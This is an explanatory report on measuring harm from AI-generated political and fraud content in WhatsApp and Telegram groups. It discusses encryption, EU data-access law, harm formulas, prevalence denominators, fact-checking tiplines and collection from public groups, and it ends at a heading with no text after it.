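# Measuring harm from AI-generated persuasion in closed messaging groups

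## What closed messaging groups hide and what has to be measured

A closed messaging group is a chat whose messages only its members can read, such as a family or neighbourhood group on WhatsApp. In many countries these groups carry a large share of everyday talk about politics, health and money. WhatsApp had nearly three billion monthly users in 2024, and Xiao, Gorelick and colleagues (2025), in *Synopsis*, cite market shares of 98.9% in Brazil and 97.1% in India for 2022. Most Brazilian mobile plans do not count WhatsApp traffic against the data allowance, so someone who receives a false story on WhatsApp may have trouble checking it elsewhere on the web. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* makes this point about the 2018 campaign.

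Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made persuasive material for closed messaging groups cheap to produce. The resulting harm is hard to estimate because outsiders cannot see what circulates in these groups, and often the company that carries the messages cannot either. Researchers estimate it from partial evidence: messages that users hand over, groups that anyone can join, surveys, experiments and records of known incidents.

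### How a message travels

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text or picture, and the recipients' phones unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers pass on the scrambled version, but the company has no key to unscramble it. Group chats, which can have up to 1,024 members, work the same way as chats between two people.

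Groups are private by default, and a manager decides who joins. The manager can also create an invitation link that admits anyone who has it. Once somebody posts that link on a website or social network, the group becomes a public group. Its messages stay encrypted, but a researcher or campaign worker can now join and read them.

WhatsApp Channels are a separate feature for one-way broadcasting. An administrator posts updates, any user can follow the channel, and WhatsApp keeps the updates on its servers.

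Telegram looks similar to users but handles encryption differently. It allows groups of up to 200,000 people and channels with unlimited audiences. Its ordinary conversations are "cloud chats", which a user can open from any device. Only "secret chats", which are tied to the device that started them, are end-to-end encrypted, according to Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption FAQ*. The security company ESET confirms that groups and channels are encrypted only between the user's device and Telegram's servers, so Telegram can technically read group messages. Published work often gets this wrong. For example, *Misinformation Campaigns* describes conversations on both apps as end-to-end encrypted.

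Most content that spreads widely does so by forwarding. WhatsApp adds a forwarding label to show that a message was forwarded, or forwarded many times, but does not pass on the name of whoever wrote it. In 2018, after rumours in India had led to mob lynchings, the company introduced the basic label and capped forwarding at 20 chats. In January 2019 it cut the cap to five chats worldwide (WhatsApp 2018, as updated). Later that year it added a double arrow for messages forwarded many times, and in April 2020 it restricted those messages to one chat at a time. It reported that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards by 25%.

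WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes in the app, puts the threshold for the double arrow at five forwards. The count travels with the message and keeps no record of earlier senders, so the label is a weak measure of reach. A joke forwarded along a chain of five relatives gets the same double arrow as a rumour on a million phones. Many copies of viral content also lack the label. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups on Brazilian politics and found that 59% of the duplicates of media WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times did not carry the mark. Users can easily avoid it, for instance by posting a saved file as if it were new. A count of labelled messages therefore gives only a minimum for the amount of viral content, and the true amount is probably much higher.

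### What encryption hides, and from whom

End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages from the messaging company, so the company cannot search its own network for a given fake video or count how many groups have received it. The company still handles some information about who is in touch with whom, because its servers must route each message to the right phones.

Researchers can't see messages in a private group unless a member shares them. Encryption protects a message in transit but not on the recipient's phone, and every method of collecting evidence relies on reading messages there. A recipient can forward a suspicious item to a tipline, a messaging account where fact-checkers assess what users send in. A recipient can also agree to data donation, giving researchers a copy of messages from their own phone. Joining public groups is easier than either, and much of the published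 evidence comes from them. Xiao and colleagues warn that people may behave differently in public groups, where they know strangers are reading, and that most WhatsApp messages are direct messages or sent in small private groups.

Even a group member, who can see a message, its timestamp and any forwarding label, cannot tell who created the content or how many other groups have received it.

### What platforms publish and what the law obliges them to share

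In March 2026, WhatsApp's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page listed four kinds of document, all responses to EU rules: reports on terrorist content, user numbers for Channels, a general transparency report and a report on dealings with businesses. None was a report on groups or forwarding.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law in Europe that forces platforms to open data to researchers. Its stronger duties fall on online platforms, which are services that store what users post and disseminate it to the public. Under Recital 14 of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, information is public if a potentially unlimited number of people can access it. If people must first join a group, the information in it is public only where the service admits them "without a human decision or selection of whom to grant access". The duties do not cover private messaging and email,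 but they may extend to public groups and open channels.

EU law treats WhatsApp as two services, Channels and private messaging. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform, the class with the heaviest duties, because Channels had reached the threshold of 45 million EU users. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) gave Meta, WhatsApp's owner, until mid-May 2026 to meet the added obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks such as electoral manipulation. The same notice explicitly excludes private messaging from the definition of an online platform. In July 2026 the Commission listed WhatsApp with 51.7 million EU users.

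An openly linked WhatsApp group probably doesn't count as an online platform, even though it seems to pass the test in recital 14 because the link lets anyone in. Tona, Beckers and van de Geer (2025) explain why in *Group Chats, Public Platforms?*, a policy paper for the Dutch regulator that predates the designation. An online platform must first be a hosting service, which stores content so people can retrieve it later, and WhatsApp holds group messages only until it has delivered them. The paper compares a strict reading of the recital, which looks at who controls access, with a flexible one, which looks at how the group functions in practice. A WhatsApp group near the 1,024-member limit with a freely shared link doesn't qualify under either reading.

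Telegram stores group messages, so it matters which reading of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies there. A large Telegram group with a public link counts as private on the strict reading and as an online platform on the flexible one. Virkkunen (2025), answering a question in the European Parliament for the Commission, said that the classification of groups should follow the DSA's definitions, but did not choose between the two readings. The DSA's rules on researcher access bind only services on the Commission's list of very large platforms, and Telegram was not on that list in July 2026.

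Those rules give researchers two routes to data (European Commission, 2025). Under Article 40(12), qualifying researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Under Article 40(4), researchers who meet further conditions can apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. The European Commission adopted the detailed procedure for non-public data in July 2025 and expected vetting to begin that October. On WhatsApp, both routes cover only Channels. The non-public route could be valuable because WhatsApp records which channel content users view, how they react, and how long and how often they use the feature. A vetted researcher could in principle request something close to true exposure data for Channels, but no such data is available for a family group.

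Most researchers will use Meta's research database, the Meta Content Library. SOMAR (2026), a social media archive at the University of Michigan, announced in spring 2026 that the library had added WhatsApp Channels. The library includes only WhatsApp channels that are verified or have at least 100 followers, and only their updates from the last 30 days; Meta's *Data dictionary* gives the same limits. According to Meta's *Guide to WhatsApp channel update data*, researchers must first find each channel's identifier and can then request updates from up to 250 channels at once. The text filter works only on the channels in that request. A team therefore needs a list of channels before a rumour starts and has to collect updates at least every 30 days.

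Researchers who work in SOMAR's secure computing environment pay $371 a month from July 2026, and newcomers also pay a $1,000 setup fee. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a civil society group, objects that Meta's interface lets researchers export only aggregated results, which it considers disproportionate for public data.

### Three uses of AI

AI leaves very different traces in these chats depending on whether it appears as content that people forward, as an account that software runs inside a group, or as a chatbot that talks to one person.

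The most familiar form of AI-generated persuasion is forwarded content, such as a cloned voice, a generated image or a speech dubbed into another language. These are synthetic media, which are images, audio or video that generative AI has made or substantially altered. They travel as files, and researchers can match copies with a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image or video that stays nearly the same after resizing or compression. An AI-run account joins a group as a member, posts and replies. It leaves no such file, so researchers have to count the account and everything it writes. For a one-to-one chatbot, the unit to count is the conversation. Nobody else is present and there may be nothing worth forwarding, so a researcher will see the conversation only if the person or the operator hands over the log.

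*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of how people in politics have used AI. It draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, about 64 hours in all, held around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan, the researchers spoke to "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India, they also spoke to creators, including influencers and political consultants. Interviewees had expected a flood of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few.

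Daepp and colleagues sort portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks:

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as India's prime minister on the body of a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the politician approves, such as holiday greetings in a cloned voice |
| Attacking | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes" proper, such as a US congressman's speech with altered words |

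Other uses did not portray anyone in particular. In "AIPasta", AI rewrites one message in many ways so that it looks like the independent opinions of many people. A burst of it followed a mistranslated government alert in Taiwan that reported a satellite as a missile. "Precision propaganda" tailors a message to a narrow audience, for example by adapting a video to the viewers' caste and occupation. There was also a lot of "slop", which is low-quality or absurd filler.

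Nearly all the uses in the catalogue involve content that people pass on. AIPasta comes closest to AI-run accounts, but in India paid humans still posted the messages and AI varied them. Precision propaganda is somewhat like a personal chatbot but doesn't hold a conversation. Campaigns did message users directly on encrypted apps, which bypassed limits on group size and other restrictions on distribution. The catalogue has no category for an account that AI runs unaided inside a group, or for a chatbot that argues with one voter at a time. Their absence is weak evidence about the present, since the fieldwork ended in June 2024 and conversational AI has improved enormously since. The sample also consists largely of experts, who can report which uses exist but not how often ordinary group members encounter them or what effect they have.

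Two of the findings affect how harm should be measured. An Indian consultant who had made a deliberately cartoonish image of a candidate said that people who understand the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". A study that counts only deceptive items will therefore miss this kind of persuasion, but it can't count every AI image as harm either, because some are greetings and jokes. Indian creators also used AI to vary captions because fact-checkers had been catching repeated text, so matching copies works worst on material whose makers most want to avoid notice.

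### From an item to a loss

Harm occurs only after several steps. Someone makes an item, an app delivers it, a person sees or hears it, the person's belief or behaviour changes, and a loss follows. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a group member who has muted the chat may never open a video that was delivered to their phone. In this report, exposure therefore means seeing or hearing an item, not just receiving it.

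In its simplest form the estimate is a product:

$$H = N \times k \times e \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of people exposed, $k$ is the average number of exposures per person, $e$ is the persuasive effect per exposure, and $c$ is the harm from each change. Persuasive effect means the average change in belief, attitude or behaviour that exposure causes, compared with no exposure.

In an invented example, an investment scam spreads as a cloned voice note. A million people hear it three times each, and each hearing has a 2 in 10,000 chance of leading the listener to send money. If each victim loses $500, that gives 1,000,000 × 3 × 0.0002 = 600 victims and a total loss of $300,000.

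To measure the harm attributable to AI, we have to subtract the harm that would have occurred without it. Suppose that without voice cloning the same gang would have sent a typed message, reaching 800,000 people 2.5 times each with an effect of 1.8 in 10,000 per exposure. That would have produced 360 victims and a loss of $180,000. The remaining $120,000, or 40% of the total loss, is attributable to AI.

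The comparison with what would have happened without AI is often the hardest part to pin down, and it varies with the use. Daepp and colleagues point out that before AI, people could often produce realistic images with cheapfakes, misleading media made by cropping, editing or false captioning. For a faked photograph, the difference AI makes may therefore be close to zero. They found larger gains in evading detection, turning text into video, and working across languages. If a campaign uses AI to dub a speech into a language in which it would otherwise have had no video, nearly all of the video's effect is due to AI.

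The effect $e$ in the product has to be averaged over exposures, not people. Suppose that 900,000 of the scam's listeners hear the note once, with an effect of 1 in 10,000, and that 100,000 gullible and very active members hear it 21 times each, with an effect of 11 in 10,000. The average person still hears it three times, and the average effect across people is still 2 in 10,000. But the expected number of victims is now 90 + 2,310 = 2,400, four times the earlier figure, because the people who hear it most are also the easiest to fool. The product can also overestimate the number of victims, because it counts every hearing equally and the twenty-first probably adds less than the first. Even so, exposure tends to vary more than persuasiveness, so $N$ and $k$ need to be measured at least as carefully as $e$.

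The cost $c$ is straightforward to estimate for fraud and manageable for health, where the loss might be a missed vaccination and the illness that follows. It is harder for politics, because a changed vote is not a loss in itself and campaigns exist to persuade. An analyst therefore has to state in advance which outcomes count. The Indian defenders in *Generative Propaganda* worried about violence between religious and caste communities, while the Taiwanese ones named threats to self-determination, and both groups named polarisation. These harms have no common unit, so it seems better to report them separately than to combine them into one figure.

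### Choosing the denominator

Prevalence is the share of a stated set of messages that has a given property, such as being AI-generated. The set needs to be stated because the same data can yield very different figures depending on which messages are counted.

Suppose, in another invented example, that a researcher could see everything in ten groups for a week. The groups have 400 members, and nobody belongs to more than one. One group has 310 members and the other nine have ten each. Members post 2,000 messages, of which 400 carry an image. Some images are repeated, so there are only 250 different ones. Three of the 250 are AI-generated, and members post these three a total of 12 times, 11 in the large group and one in a small group. All ten members of the small group see the image posted there, and 90 of the 310 members of the large group see at least one of the AI-generated images.

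The same idea extends to shares of images, groups or people:

| Share of… | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all messages that carry an AI image | 12 ÷ 2,000 | 0.6% |
| image messages that carry an AI image | 12 ÷ 400 | 3% |
| different images that are AI-generated | 3 ÷ 250 | 1.2% |
| groups that received an AI image | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| people whose phone received one | 320 ÷ 400 | 80% |
| people who saw one | 100 ÷ 400 | 25% |

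All six figures are correct, so a headline could use either "under 1%" or "four in five". If all 12 posts had gone to a single small group, the first three figures would not change, but the share of people whose phone received an AI image would drop from 80% to 2.5%.

The harm equation needs the last row, because $N$ is the number of people who saw at least one of the posts, which here is 100. To calculate $k$, the researcher needs a count of viewings. If each of the 90 people in the large group saw four of the posts and each of the ten in the small group saw one, there were 370 viewings, or 3.7 per exposed person. The researcher can't calculate $N$ or $k$ from a share of messages without also knowing how large the groups are and how much their members read.

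*Misinformation Campaigns* reports that the fact-checking agency Lupa examined the 50 most-shared images from 350 monitored public political groups before Brazil's 2018 election and found nearly 92% of them fake or misleading. Because the sample included only the most-shared images, this figure does not show what share of all images in those groups was misleading, let alone what share of everything Brazilians saw on WhatsApp.

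The numerator is also uncertain. In the invented example, the researcher knows which three images are AI-generated, but a real detection procedure would find only some of the AI-generated images. The share it finds is called detector recall. If recall were 50%, the true count would be about twice the number of correct detections.

### Which method informs which link

No method covers the whole chain, and several cover only part of one link.

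| Link | What an analyst needs to know | Methods that inform it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes an item | Whether AI made it, and for what purpose | AI detection on a sample of messages; interviews with creators | Items the detector misses; creators who refuse to talk |
| An app delivers it | How many groups and phones received it | Public groups; data donation; tiplines, which show that an item exists but not how common it is; the Meta Content Library, for channels only | Private groups from which nobody donates |
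| A person sees it | People exposed and exposures each | Surveys; data donation combined with questions to the donors; viewing records for channels, if a regulator grants access | Faulty memory; messages that arrive but go unread |
| Belief or behaviour changes | Persuasive effect per exposure | Field experiments on app users; persuasion tests that imitate a group chat | How long the effect lasts outside the study |
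| A loss follows | Cost of each change | Records of known incidents, traced back to the messages | Harm that nobody reported; other causes of the same loss |
| Comparison without AI | What would have circulated anyway | Experiments that set AI-made items against human-made ones; cheapfakes in the same samples | How much the makers would have produced by hand |

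## Running and reading a tipline

A tipline is the simplest way to get evidence out of private chats. The Brazilian agency Lupa was already asking its readers for suspicious WhatsApp messages in 2018 (Poynter, 2018). One of the largest early collections of tips came during that year's presidential election. Comprova, a joint project of 24 Brazilian newsrooms, received 105,078 messages from the public in 12 weeks, according to Burgos in *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*.

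### Opening the number and receiving tips

The operator first needs software that can handle thousands of chats at once. Comprova connected its number to Zendesk, a customer-service platform, through a WhatsApp programming interface that no non-governmental organisation had used before. Zendesk stored every message in structured form, along with 87.6 gigabytes of attachments. The tipline for India's 2019 general election ran on Check, open-source software from the non-profit Meedan.

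People then have to hear about the tipline's number. PROTO, the Indian media organisation that ran the 2019 tipline, publicised it through the national and international press and Facebook advertisements. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) notes that nothing inside WhatsApp prompted users to send tips. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to reach tipline services, a fact-checking feature in the electoral authority's chatbot that was fed by fact-checkers' tiplines. Voters could presumably come across that feature without having heard of any fact-checker.

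Many of the messages that arrive at a tipline are not tips. Comprova's log held 242,124 sent and received messages, and Burgos had to remove welcome messages and journalists' replies before analysing the rest. People have asked Indian tiplines what the capital of India is, or to be added to a news group. Others send advertising or follow up on requests that haven't been answered yet. A hostile group could also flood a tipline or fill it with planted material, so Kazemi and colleagues recommend menus and a cap on requests per user.

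### Grouping near-duplicates

A popular rumour reaches a tipline hundreds of times in slightly different forms, and the operator wants to check it only once. For images, software computes a perceptual hash of each picture and counts the positions at which two hashes differ. Kazemi and colleagues used PDQ, a hashing method from Facebook, and treated two images as similar if their hashes differed in fewer than 31 positions. (Their paper lists the hashes as 64 bits long, but PDQ hashes have 256 bits. At 64 bits, about a third of all unrelated pairs would pass this test by chance.) A clustering algorithm then sorted 34,655 different pictures into 23,597 groups of similar images.

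A text that people retype or translate needs a comparison of meaning. A language model converts each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that messages with similar meanings point in similar directions. For two messages with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

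The cosine similarity of two message vectors equals 1 when they point the same way. Kazemi and colleagues compared each new message with all earlier ones to find the most similar. If the similarity was at least 0.9, the new message joined that message's group. Otherwise, it started a new group. Their model covered English and six Indian languages, so a Hindi rumour and its English translation could end up in the same group.

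The threshold affects every later count, because one that is too strict splits a big rumour into several small ones, and one that is too loose merges separate rumours. The model reached an F1 score of 0.73 overall and about 0.85 on English and Hindi. F1 has a maximum of 1 and rewards both finding true matches and avoiding false ones. An Indian journalist checked three messages from each of the 559 clusters that held at least five different texts, and in 98% of them all three messages made the same claim. This suggests that the software rarely merged separate rumours, but the check could not detect rumours that it had wrongly split.

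Tiplines usually match voice notes by transcribing them with speech recognition and comparing the transcripts as text. This matters in countries where people send more voice notes than typed messages. At Comprova, 30 viral recordings accounted for 1,642 submissions, about a third of all the audio it received. Video needs hashes for the pictures and a transcript for the soundtrack.

Grouping by content makes AI-generated items hard to count, because a typed rumour, a cloned voice reading it aloud and a dubbed video of it can all end up in one group if they make the same claim. The operator therefore has to label each file, rather than each group, as AI-generated or not. The operator also has to keep the original recordings, since a transcript contains none of the acoustic traces that a detector looks for. Embeddings help with AI-reworded versions of a message, which still mean nearly the same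 thing and will mostly stay together.

### Checking, replying and logging

A fact-checker next looks for evidence on each group and gives it a verdict. If the claim already has one, the software can reply to the sender at once. The sender of a new claim has to wait, and the best figures on how long come from Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*. They studied tips sent from March to May 2021 to the Ekta consortium, six Indian fact-checking organisations that each ran a tipline. They kept 580 claims, sent by 451 users, from the text tips that fact-checkers had processed. Of these claims, 271 were in English, 199 in Hindi and 110 in Telugu.

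The organisations took 2.92 days on average to publish a fact-check after a claim first arrived, and they finished about 94% within four days. English claims took 2.15 days and Telugu claims 3.2. Weighting the averages for the three languages by number of claims gives about 2.6 days overall, so the 2.92 figure may be slightly high. In the 2019 data, half of a claim's submissions arrived within about five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. If rumours spread at a similar pace in 2021, most people who asked about a new claim did so before a fact-check was published.

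Fact-checkers rated 105 of the 580 claims false, 33 partially false and 58 true. The other 384 (66%) were out of scope, inconclusive or too vague to check. False and partially false claims made up 24% of the total but 70% of those that received a substantive verdict. Neither figure measures how much of what Indians read on WhatsApp was false.

A useful log records the time of each submission, its format, the group it came from, any forwarding label, a pseudonymous code for the sender, the verdict and the time of the reply. Researchers can then count submissions, different items, groups and senders separately, since these totals can differ widely. The largest election rumour of 2019, which told voters missing from the roll to demand a "challenge vote", was a single claim that accounted for 2,121 submissions and 213 different texts in five languages. In Shahi and Hale's data, 59 people, or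 13% of the users, sent about a third of the claims.

### How much of what circulates reaches a tipline

Kazemi and colleagues compared tips with an independent record of the same period, which is rarely possible. The Indian tipline received 157,995 messages between March and June 2019, of which 82,676 were distinct. Over the same four months, other researchers collected 668,829 texts and 1.3 million images from more than 5,000 public groups about Indian politics. Kazemi and colleagues matched the two collections using the hashes and embeddings described above.

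| | Images | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Tipline groups with at least one match in the public groups | 25% of 23,597 | 93% of 257 |
| Items with over 100 shares in the public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Shares in the public groups that came after the tipline had received the item | 38.9% | 32% |

The gap between 25% and 93% in the first row is partly due to how the groups were selected. The 25% is for all groups of images, including pictures that one person sent once, while the 93% is only for text groups with at least five different messages and a checkable claim. Such popular items are more likely to have a match. The 75% of image groups without a match may well have come from private chats, as Kazemi and colleagues suggest, but some probably came from public groups that nobody was monitoring.

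The main result, in the second row, is that a tipline with about a tenth of the public groups' message volume caught two-thirds of their most popular images. It did much worse on text, though still better than relying on published fact-checks, which matched only 12 of the 119 most popular text groups (10%). Coverage also rose with popularity, so a tipline is a better guide to the biggest rumours than to the many small ones.

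Tips were often early as well. About half of the images that appeared in both places reached the public groups first, but among the tenth with the most shares, about 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues infer that these images had been passing through private chats before they surfaced in public. But only 38.9% of image shares in the public groups came after the tipline had the image, which is surprisingly low given the 80% figure. Both figures can be right if the remaining 20% included the most heavily shared images of all, in which case the tipline's head start covers fewer shares than the 80% suggests.

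All of this predates the widespread use of generative AI. The three images that people sent most often in 2019 were an old government circular taken out of context, a false claim about Pakistani flags at a rally, and doctored screenshots of a news programme. It is still unknown whether a tipline would catch 67% of popular synthetic images.

### A tipline for suspected AI only

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit accepts only audio and video that users suspect of being AI-generated. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking alliance, opened the unit's tipline in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election. Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) describes the tipline as a joint effort with Meta. Raina (2024), the unit's head, reports in *Year of elections* that it had received "hundreds" of unique files by that August, most of them videos. This is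 far fewer than the 2019 tipline's 82,676 different items.

The unit's staff review every file. If they suspect AI in any part of it, they run several detection tools, and if at least three tools indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. Its mandate is to establish whether a recording is authentic and doesn't extend to whether the speaker's claims are true, so it adds any available fact-checks from 12 partner media organisations.

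The unit sorts files into "deepfake", "cheapfake", "manipulated" and "AI-generated". A harmless clip that its subject agreed to can be AI-generated without being a deepfake. The unit also applies "cheapfake" to videos that combine an AI voice with pictures made without generative AI, although the voice makes them synthetic media. Raina reports that during the election the unit saw fewer deepfakes and more videos with synthetic audio tracks, including many of these "cheapfakes". A researcher who copied the unit's labels without recoding them would therefore undercount AI-generated media. The three-tool rule probably also causes undercounting, since detection tools have difficulty detecting synthetic speech over music or noise.

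Restricting intake to suspected AI also makes the unit's percentages useless as estimates of prevalence. Suppose 10,000 different videos circulate in a month and 100 of them, or 1%, are AI-generated. Users suspect that 60 of the AI videos and 90 genuine ones are AI-generated, and send all 150 to an AI-only tipline, which correctly reports that 40% of its intake is AI-generated. A general tipline gets the same 150 videos plus 850 others that people doubt for other reasons, none of them AI-generated, and correctly reports 6%.

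False alarms of this kind occur. Tech Policy Press describes a case from Georgia in which a similar service flagged a video from a court case as AI-generated because it had blurred sections and a red circle. Experts had to explain that these were ordinary edits.

Fact-checkers who take on rumours of every kind report lower shares of AI content. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) found that 20% of the 1,067 fact-checks published by the Indian organisation BOOM in 2025 involved AI, double the earlier share. But editors chose what to check, and they may favour AI fakes because such fakes are new and make good stories.

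### Brazil's 2026 election

There seems to be no published count of tips from Brazil's 2026 campaign, which should have been a good test of tiplines given the country's experience with them and how much cheaper AI had become. Lupa released a long report on 27 July 2026 about how electoral falsehoods had changed since 2016. In *Como o WhatsApp se tornou a linha central de transmissão*, Caniato (2026) summarises the report's finding that WhatsApp is fast and hard to trace, and that it helps rumours from other networks go viral. The finding does not include a rate. The report's most prominent number, which O Popular gives, covers politicians' statements, not tips. Of the statements Lupa had checked over five election cycles, 34% were entirely true.

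Lupa's other figures measure different things. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports a 308% rise in fake content made with AI, roughly a fourfold increase. According to Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), AI items had grown to 25% of Lupa's checks in Brazil. Like BOOM's 20%, this describes a fact-checker's output. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that Lupa and the university FAAP identified at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, and found that detection tools often missed them.

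Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports that by October, Lupa's VigIA project had analysed 920 campaign items that used AI and classed 554 of them (60%) as deepfakes. Because the collection contained only items that used AI, the percentage doesn't measure how much of the campaign was AI-generated.

The closest thing to a trend in submissions comes from a forensics group at the University of Campinas, which told Pesquisa FAPESP that manipulated videos were apparently becoming more common. The group had received only 20 suspect videos in the previous year. Chance alone could easily move a yearly count that small by nine in either direction, and one new partner organisation could double it.

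### Why tips are not a sample

A tip depends on several things besides the item's circulation. For a given item, the expected number of tips is roughly

$$T = V \times a \times s \times f$$

where $V$ is the number of people who see it, $a$ is the share of them who know the tipline's number, $s$ is the share of those who find the item doubtful, and $f$ is the share of doubters who bother to forward it. Only $V$ is about exposure, and the other three can vary by a factor of ten or more between groups of people or kinds of item.

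Awareness of a tipline depends on advertising. PROTO advertised most heavily in Hindi and English, and those languages made up 47% and 35% of the messages with checkable claims, while Marathi, Telugu and Tamil each had about 2%. Some of that gap reflects which languages Indians write in, but nobody can say how much. Shahi and Hale found that none of the 451 users in their data had sent claims to more than one organisation, and infer that each organisation has its own audience. But in a country with more than 400 million WhatsApp accounts, a sample that small would show almost no overlap even if the organisations shared an audience. The result mainly rules out a small group of people who write to every tipline.

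Suspicion is even less uniform. During the 2018 Brazilian campaign, the press widely covered a rumour that the Workers' Party candidate had handed out "erotic baby bottles", yet none of the 200 images that Comprova received most often were about gender, abortion or guns. Burgos suggests that Comprova's users may have found such stories too silly to ask about, or that the stories may have stayed in circles that never wrote to Comprova. Memes were also scarce, possibly because a joke doesn't claim to be true. Openly artificial AI satire and flattery may go unreported for the same reason.

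A convincing fake raises the opposite problem, because fewer people suspect it and report it. The World Economic Forum's *Curbing misinformation in India* (2024) notes that the Indian deepfake tipline depends on users being able to spot synthetic media. Suppose two cloned voice notes each reach a million people, 1% of whom know the tipline's number, and 5% of those who know the number and doubt the note forward it. A crude clone that makes 20% of listeners suspicious would generate 100 tips, while a good one that makes only 1% suspicious would generate five. Ranking the notes by tips would put the crude clone far ahead, although the good one has probably deceived more people.

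This bias is limited because people also send in things they believe or hope are true and want confirmed, and 58 of Shahi and Hale's claims were true. An outrageous statement in a flawless cloned voice may still prompt questions because of its content. But a calm, plausible fake, such as a relative's voice asking for a small loan, is probably the hardest kind for a tipline to catch.

Changes over time are no safer than levels. Suppose a television campaign about deepfakes publicises a tipline, and that exactly the same amount of material circulates before and after it:

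| | AI items, before | Other items, before | AI items, after | Other items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see an item | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Know the number | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Doubt the item | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Forward it | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Tips | 50 | 400 | 300 | 1,200 |

Tips about AI items rise sixfold, and their share of all tips goes from 11% to 20%, although the circulation of these items has not changed. Both increases are due entirely to publicity, which tripled the number of people who knew where to send tips and made them warier of AI. A newspaper could still report either figure as a surge in deepfakes.

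An analyst can remove part of this effect by dividing the sixfold rise in AI tips by the threefold rise in other tips, which cancels the change in awareness and leaves a factor of two. This is still too high, since the true factor is one, because the campaign also changed what people found suspicious. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit has this problem even without a campaign, because its bot offers users short videos on how to recognise synthetic media. Operators can help by logging the dates of their advertising, asking new senders where they found the number, and reporting separately on people who used the tipline before a campaign. A campaign doesn't add people to this last group, though it may make them more suspicious too.

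### Early discovery and real test items

These biases matter little when the question is whether an item exists. One tip is enough to show that a particular cloned voice is in circulation, and the 2019 comparison suggests that the tip will often arrive before the item spreads widely in public groups. Some items may appear only in tips. Comprova's editors received several conspiracy theories that they could not find on the open web. These were harder to check, but researchers who watched only public sites would have missed them. The overlap between tips and another source can also help researchers estimate how many items neither has caught.

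Tiplines also supply realistic material for testing AI detectors. A video that has passed through several phones has lost quality through compression and may have gained captions, music or a second soundtrack. Laboratory test sets often lack these changes. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) describes the Indian technology group's work on how to release the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's data ethically, including interviews with potential users. The data includes expert verdicts and shows the languages and kinds of fake that people encounter.

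Files that get an expert verdict of AI manipulation from the unit are probably easier to detect than average, though, because a user first has to find them suspicious and at least three tools have to agree. A detector that finds 90% of these files might find far fewer of the AI-generated items in an ordinary family group, where both listeners and tools have missed many of them. To measure detector recall fairly, researchers also need files collected whether or not anyone found them suspicious.

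## Collecting messages from public groups

A researcher who joins a public group receives everything its members post, including material that nobody found suspicious enough to send to a tipline. One phone can follow hundreds of groups, so collections contain millions of messages. The main weakness is that researchers can only find groups that somebody has advertised.

### Finding and choosing groups

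Because WhatsApp offers no way to search for groups, researchers look for invitation links, which all begin with the same web address, on search engines, social networks and directory sites. Garimella and Tyson (2018), in *WhatsApp, Doc?*, found links to 2,500 groups this way and used a script to join 200 of them chosen at random. Over six months in 2017, they collected 454,000 messages from 178 of the groups. The other 22 had disappeared or had no messages. The random sample included groups about shopping deals, sex and learning English, so researchers interested in politics usually search for the names of parties and politicians. That guarantees plenty of political content, but they can't use the sample to measure how common such content is on WhatsApp.

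Researchers can't collect messages from many of the groups whose invite links they find. *Analyzing and characterizing political discussions in WhatsApp public groups* (2018) started with 21,350 links, of which 13,525 worked. From a shortlist of 773 groups, the team had the time and phone numbers to join 127, and it kept the 81 with at least 64 members, deliberately excluding smaller groups. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), on Venezuelan refugees, started with 280 links and got into about 200 groups. Owners had revoked most of the other links. If owners who revoke links quickly are warier of strangers, a team that collects links slowly will miss their groups.

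Screening the groups also changes the results. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) cut its sample from 282 groups to 227 by dropping those that were for buying and selling or had no real conversation. Removing trading groups raises the share of every other kind of message, so a study should publish its screening rules along with its percentages.

### Joining, recording and removing personal data

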